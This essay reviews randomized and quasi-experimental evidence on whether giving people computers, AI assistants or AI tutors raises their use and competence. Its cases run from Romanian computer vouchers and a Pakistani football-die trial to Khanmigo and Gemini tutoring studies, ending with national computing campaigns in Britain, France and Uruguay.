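In Lima, researchers gave about 1,000 children an XO laptop to keep at home. *One Laptop per Child at Home* (Beuermann, Cristia and colleagues, 2015) reports that the children scored about 0.8 standard deviations higher on a test of XO skills, but their teachers said they put less effort into schoolwork. An earlier version of the paper, *Home Computers and Child Outcomes*, adds that the children were no better at using the internet or a Windows computer, whose software was unlike the XO's.

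### Home computers in Romania and California

Romania passed a law in 2004 to help poor families buy a computer, with the stated aim of promoting competence in computing. *Home Computer Use and the Development of Human Capital* (Malamud and Pop-Eleches, 2010) studies the 2008 round, when 52,212 eligible families applied for 35,484 vouchers worth €200 each. The government ranked the families by income per head and gave vouchers to those below a cut-off of about $27 a month. Nobody knew the cut-off in advance, so families just below it should have been much like those just above it, except that they got a voucher. Comparing these two groups, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, can be nearly as convincing as a random draw.

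Interviewers visited 3,354 of the families about a year later. Near the cut-off, a voucher made a family over 50 percentage points more likely to own a computer, and children in these families used one for about three more hours a week. They scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on a 12-question test of computer knowledge. But their school grades in mathematics, Romanian and English were about a third of a standard deviation lower.

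How children used the computers may explain both results. The education ministry offered 530 free multimedia lessons, but only 9 per cent of families had any educational software installed, while 65 per cent had games. Children with a voucher also read less for pleasure and may have done less homework. Playing games still involves starting programs and finding files, so it can teach some computer skills.

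Fairlie and Robinson (2013), in *Experimental Evidence on the Effects of Home Computers on Academic Achievement*, ran a similar test in California. They recruited 1,123 pupils without a home computer, most of them 12 or 13 years old, and gave refurbished PCs to 559 of them, chosen at random. The rest got theirs at the end of the school year. The PCs came with Microsoft Word and Excel but no lessons. By the end of the year, 81 per cent of the first group and 26 per cent of the second said they had a computer at home, and the first group used one for 2.5 more hours a week. Grades, test scores and attendance did not differ between the two groups.

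This trial comes close to testing whether access explains the gap between word processors and spreadsheets, because the PCs came with both. Fairlie and Robinson asked 707 of the pupils what they used a computer for and what they could do with one.

| Pupils' answers at the end of the year | Without a free PC (per cent) | Difference with a free PC (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Used a word processor | 36 | +2 |
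| Used a spreadsheet | 12 | +2 |
| Knew how to enter a formula in a spreadsheet | 21 | −3 |

All three differences could be due to chance. For formulas, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of about 3, so the free PCs can't have taught many pupils to write one. These are self-reports after a few months, from children who rarely had a reason to calculate anything in a spreadsheet. But they fit the pattern among adults in Spain, where far more people had access to a computer than used advanced spreadsheet functions. More pupils said they could enter a formula than said they used spreadsheets, so counts of recent use can miss people who have a skill.

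| Trial | Use of computers | Computer skill | School results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural Peru, laptops through schools | Higher at home, little change in class | Higher on the XO, little or no change elsewhere | No gain in test scores |
| Lima, laptops at home | Higher | Higher on the XO, no change on Windows | Less effort, according to teachers |
| Romania, vouchers | Higher | Higher | Lower grades |
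| California, free PCs | Higher | No change | No change |

The Californian pupils may have learned nothing measurable from the free PCs because they were not beginners. Even without a computer at home, they used one for about four hours a week, mostly at school or in places such as a library or a friend's house. Probably fewer of the Romanian children could use a computer elsewhere. People seem to learn to operate a computer when they first get one, but spending more hours on games or social networks doesn't teach them formulas. The difference in results could also come partly from measurement, since Malamud and Pop-Eleches tested the children, while Fairlie and Robinson relied on the pupils' own answers.

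### Why football makers ignored a better die

Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017), in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, found that factory owners may ignore a tool even when it would save them money. The study took place in Sialkot, a Pakistani city that makes about 30 million footballs a year. A standard ball has 20 hexagonal panels and 12 pentagonal ones, which workers cut from sheets of artificial leather by pressing down a metal die. The researchers designed a die that cut more pentagons from each sheet. It reduced total costs by about 1 per cent, a worthwhile saving in an industry where profit margins average 8 per cent.

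In May 2012 the researchers gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms, along with a blueprint and a 30-minute demonstration, according to J-PAL's summary of the project, *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*. Fifteen months later, only five had made more than 1,000 balls with it. The die itself was not at fault, since one of the city's largest firms had bought 40 of the dies without receiving anything from the researchers.

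That large firm paid its cutters a monthly salary and a bonus. More than 90 per cent of firms paid by the piece, so a cutter who worked more slowly while learning the new die would earn less, and the owner would keep all the savings on leather. Some workers told the owners that the die didn't work. Unlike the person who learned formulas in the earlier example of the accountant and the shop manager, cutters in Sialkot who were paid by the piece would not gain from the time they spent learning.

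The researchers tested this explanation in the 31 original firms still in business. They reminded all the owners about the die. In 15 randomly chosen firms, they also explained the conflict over pay and offered one cutter and one printer a bonus of about a month's earnings for showing the owner that they could use the die. Thirteen firms in each group had not yet adopted it. Within six months, five of the 13 in the bonus group had adopted the die, while none of the 13 in the other group had.

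The numbers are small, but chance is an unlikely explanation. If five of those 26 firms would have adopted the die anyway, random assignment would have put all five in the bonus group only about once in 50 draws.

The two bonuses came to $270, and the median firm could have saved about $413 a month, so an owner who paid them would have recovered the money in about three weeks. Atkin and colleagues suggest that owners either did not think of changing how they paid their workers or expected the change to cause more trouble than it was worth. Their evidence can't distinguish between these explanations.

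The effect of the money is also hard to separate from the effect of the demonstration. To earn the bonus, workers had to use the die in front of the owner, who then saw an employee succeed with it. The researchers only offered to demonstrate the die again to the other owners, which may have been less convincing. The trial shows that the bonus and the demonstration worked together, and that the main obstacle was the relationship between owners and workers, since both groups had the same die.

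### Giving workers AI, and encouraging them to use it

At work, too, many people who are given access to AI don't use it. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a trial at the Chinese company Alibaba in which some customer-service agents got an AI assistant that suggested replies, and could decide in each chat whether to use them. Of these agents, 17.9 per cent never used a suggestion, while 6.2 per cent used the assistant in every chat. Newer agents and those with lower customer ratings tended to use it more, as one would expect if they had the most to gain.

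Office workers with an AI assistant built into their software also use it irregularly. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) cites a study of more than 7,000 such workers, who used the assistant in 41 per cent of weeks on average. It also cites three trials with 4,867 software engineers, in which those using GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, completed 26 per cent more pull requests (proposed changes to a program that colleagues accepted). Engineers write code regularly, so they have many chances to recover the time they spend learning a coding tool.

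Telling people how useful AI could be doesn't seem to be enough to get them to use it. In *The Adoption of ChatGPT* (2024), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations and gave some of them, chosen at random, experts' estimates of how much time ChatGPT could save in their jobs. The information changed these workers' beliefs and intentions but had little effect on how many went on to use ChatGPT. Low expectations were apparently not their main obstacle. The experiment comes close to testing whether mistaken beliefs keep shop managers from learning formulas. An employer's encouragement, which went with much higher AI use in the seven-country survey, may work better than an expert's estimate because it gives workers permission.

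Trials of AI training are harder to interpret because of what they measure. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studied 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc., all of whom had Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Some pairs of employees followed a set procedure for using the AI together, while others worked however they liked. Each person then had either a standard introduction to Copilot's features or a session that presented the AI as a "thought partner".

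The pairs who followed the procedure were the same pairs who got the "thought partner" lesson, so any difference in how they did on the later task might be due to the lesson or to their experience an hour or two earlier. The researchers measured document quality and people's beliefs on the day of the trial, so it can't show whether either lesson led people to use Copilot more the following month. To find out, they would have to check usage logs and finished work three or six months later.

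### Working without the AI afterwards

AI can raise people's output without making them more competent, so researchers need to test competence with the AI taken away. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports an online experiment in which 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 worked on a business problem with or without an AI assistant, then did a further exercise without one. The assistant narrowed the gap between more and less educated people on the first task, but education still affected how well they worked unaided.

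People who used the assistant heavily did well on the first task regardless of effort. In the unaided exercise, heavy users did substantially better only if they had worked hard on the first task. But participants chose how hard to work, so the diligent ones might have done better anyway.

Students showed a similar split. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, some with AI and some without. Those with AI scored higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards, and part of the gain remained a week later. The gain lasted among students who used the AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. Again, the students chose how to use it. This may explain why the BCG consultants in the earlier laboratory test completed a programming task with ChatGPT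 without learning to code, since they had little reason to study what it wrote.

These experiments tested what people knew about a topic or a business problem, not their skill with AI. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), a study of AI training, defines that skill to include checking AI output for accuracy, bias and relevance. Planting a wrong formula in a budget spreadsheet, as suggested earlier, would test it.

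### A teacher's lesson plan and a pupil's choice

Two trials of AI tutors published in 2026 had very different results. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI, describes a trial in junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers in 24 randomly chosen mathematics classes used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their weekly lessons, and another 24 classes served as a comparison. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes a trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee, where pupils practised on the Khan Academy website in daily remedial mathematics sessions. The site's AI tutor, Khanmigo, would coach them without giving the answer, but they had to open it themselves.

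| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Eight weeks | Two school years |
| Who mainly decided when to use the AI | The teacher | The pupil |
| Use | 69 per cent uptake, higher than the researchers expected | Infrequent, and seldom for real mathematical discussion |
| Average gain in mathematics (standard deviations) | 0.26 | 0.06 to 0.08 over a school year |

The AI may not have contributed to the Tennessee gain. According to *One Click Away*, the gain was similar to those that pupils elsewhere had made from Khan Academy practice without an AI tutor. LA School Report says nearly all the pupils tried Khanmigo at least once, so they knew about it. "The issue is that most students don't use it that way," Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, referring to its use as a good tutor. LA School Report also describes another AI tutoring programme, in which pupils averaged about two minutes a week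 in one school district and five in another, instead of the planned two half-hour sessions.

In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, the organisation's founder, Sal Khan, emphasises a higher figure from the Tennessee trial, an estimated gain of 0.14 standard deviations for a full year of active participation. That figure is a reasonable guide to what regular practice could do for a pupil, but a school deciding whether to buy the software needs the lower one, because some of its pupils won't take part.

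The teacher's role probably explains much of the difference in use. A pupil in Sierra Leone didn't have to decide to open the AI during a lesson built around it, whereas a pupil in Tennessee could finish a session without asking Khanmigo a single question. Oreopoulos's slides on two earlier experiments with Khan Academy, *Teaching Teachers To Use Computer Assisted Learning*, support this. They report that scores rose only where teachers made enough time for practice, and recommend at least an hour a week. A trial in 83 Indian schools, all of which had Khan Academy, tested more directly whether extra help with organising its use would improve results. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, by Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, reports that it did.

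Whether support explains the difference in test scores is much less certain. The two trials also differed in their pupils, their software, their tests and what the comparison classes were doing. Eight weeks is short enough that novelty could have affected the results. The Sierra Leone estimate is also imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from the reported *p*-value of 0.029, runs from roughly 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be as small as the one in Tennessee. Khan Academy had no part in designing or running the Tennessee trial, but Google, which makes Gemini, helped to run the one in Sierra Leone. Google's involvement is a good reason to want an independent repeat, though it doesn't make the result wrong.

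A better test would compare teacher-led classes with classes where pupils direct their own work, both with and without AI, in the same schools. If the teacher-led classes did equally well with and without AI, the benefit would come from the organised practice.

### National campaigns in Britain, France and Uruguay

Governments and broadcasters have tried to teach computing to entire countries, usually without a comparison group. The BBC's Computer Literacy Project, which began broadcasting on television in January 1982, aimed to show adults with no experience what computers could do and to let them learn by programming one. Viewers could take a course in BASIC, and the BBC commissioned a home computer from the Cambridge company Acorn to go with the programmes. The BBC and Acorn had expected to sell about 12,000, but sales eventually passed a million. Under a separate scheme, the government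 paid half the cost of a computer for every secondary school.

The BBC Micro clearly reached many people, but the evidence that it taught lasting skills is mainly memories. Tilly Blyth's *The Legacy of the BBC Micro* (2012) collects many of these, including accounts from people who went on to careers in computing. The accounts are believable, but people with such careers are the most likely to remember the machine fondly, and some would have found another computer to learn on. Acorn's engineers later designed the ARM processor, whose descendants run most mobile phones, but this major success for a small group of specialists is little evidence of what the average viewer learned.

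British schools did not keep up the emphasis on programming. By 2012, when the Royal Society published *Shut down or restart?*, many pupils were learning little beyond how to use office software, and the society called for more computer science. Schools may have been right to teach what more pupils would use. But there would have been less need to revive programming lessons thirty years later if the campaign had made programming a common skill among adults.

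France's *Informatique pour tous* ("computing for all") was faster and more centralised. In January 1985, Prime Minister Laurent Fabius announced that the government would put about 120,000 computers into 50,000 schools and other educational institutions and train 110,000 teachers, nearly all within the year. Pupils were to learn what computers could do and write simple programs in languages such as BASIC and Logo, and the public could use the computer rooms outside school hours. Many of the machines came from Thomson, a state-owned French company, and were incompatible with the IBM-type PCs that offices were buying. Teachers received only about a week of training.

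The campaign had largely faded by the end of the decade. Its critics blame the rushed training and the choice of machines. Both complaints are plausible given the Peruvian trials, where children's skills on the XO carried over poorly to other computers. But France tried to equip every school at almost the same time, which left no similar pupils outside the programme to compare with. We therefore can't tell whether French adults in their fifties who are good with computers today learned in 1985 or at work ten years later.

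Uruguay later gave an XO laptop to every child in its state primary schools. Some children were too old to benefit, so a study by Yanguas, cited by Cueto and colleagues, could compare age groups with more and less exposure to the programme. The study found no effect on how many people finished secondary school or entered higher education, but some evidence that students moved away from degrees in science and technology towards the social sciences. These outcomes don't measure computer skill, which the laptops could still have improved.

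The Romanian vouchers provide the best evidence on lasting skill, because they were part of a national programme and the researchers tested the children. Malamud and Pop-Eleches also interviewed 647 families who had applied four years earlier, in 2005. By the time of the interviews, many families without a voucher had bought a computer too, and the gap in ownership had shrunk to 17 percentage points. Children in the voucher group did better on two of the three measures of computer skill, but the sample was too small for a firm conclusion. The programme may have given some children a head start, with others catching up later.

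### From a few schools to a whole country

Giving people free machines raised use in all of these trials, most clearly where they could take the machines home. A teacher's lesson plan in Sierra Leone and a bonus in Sialkot, Pakistan, seem to have raised it further among people who already had the tool. Competence improved more narrowly. Children learned to operate the machine they had, but there is no sign that a free computer taught them to write formulas. The Sialkot bonus is the only help described here that depended on showing competence, and a worker had to show it to only one employer, with one die.

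Applying these results to most adults requires some guesswork. A new office worker might learn more from a free computer than a Californian teenager did, because schoolchildren rarely have accounts to keep. The Sialkot result is a reason to ask, in any workplace, who pays for the time spent learning and who keeps the savings. The size of the effect there depended on piece rates and on a bonus that was unusually small relative to the savings, so it would be different elsewhere.

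A small trial may also miss benefits that appear only when most people have a skill. If every adult could write formulas, employers might redesign jobs around the skill, and people would practise it more. The Peruvian programme equipped whole schools, which should have let teachers redesign their lessons, but they mostly didn't. However, a school can't change what local employers want, so teaching the skill across an entire country might still bring these wider benefits.

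Attendance limits what even a good course can achieve. By the earlier estimate, another 9 to 30 per cent of Spain's adults would have to learn to write a formula before a majority could. Suppose a national course attracted a quarter of all adults, none of whom could already write one. To reach the lower figure, 36 per cent of them would have to learn how and remember it. The course could not reach the higher figure even if everyone learned, because only 25 per cent of adults had enrolled.
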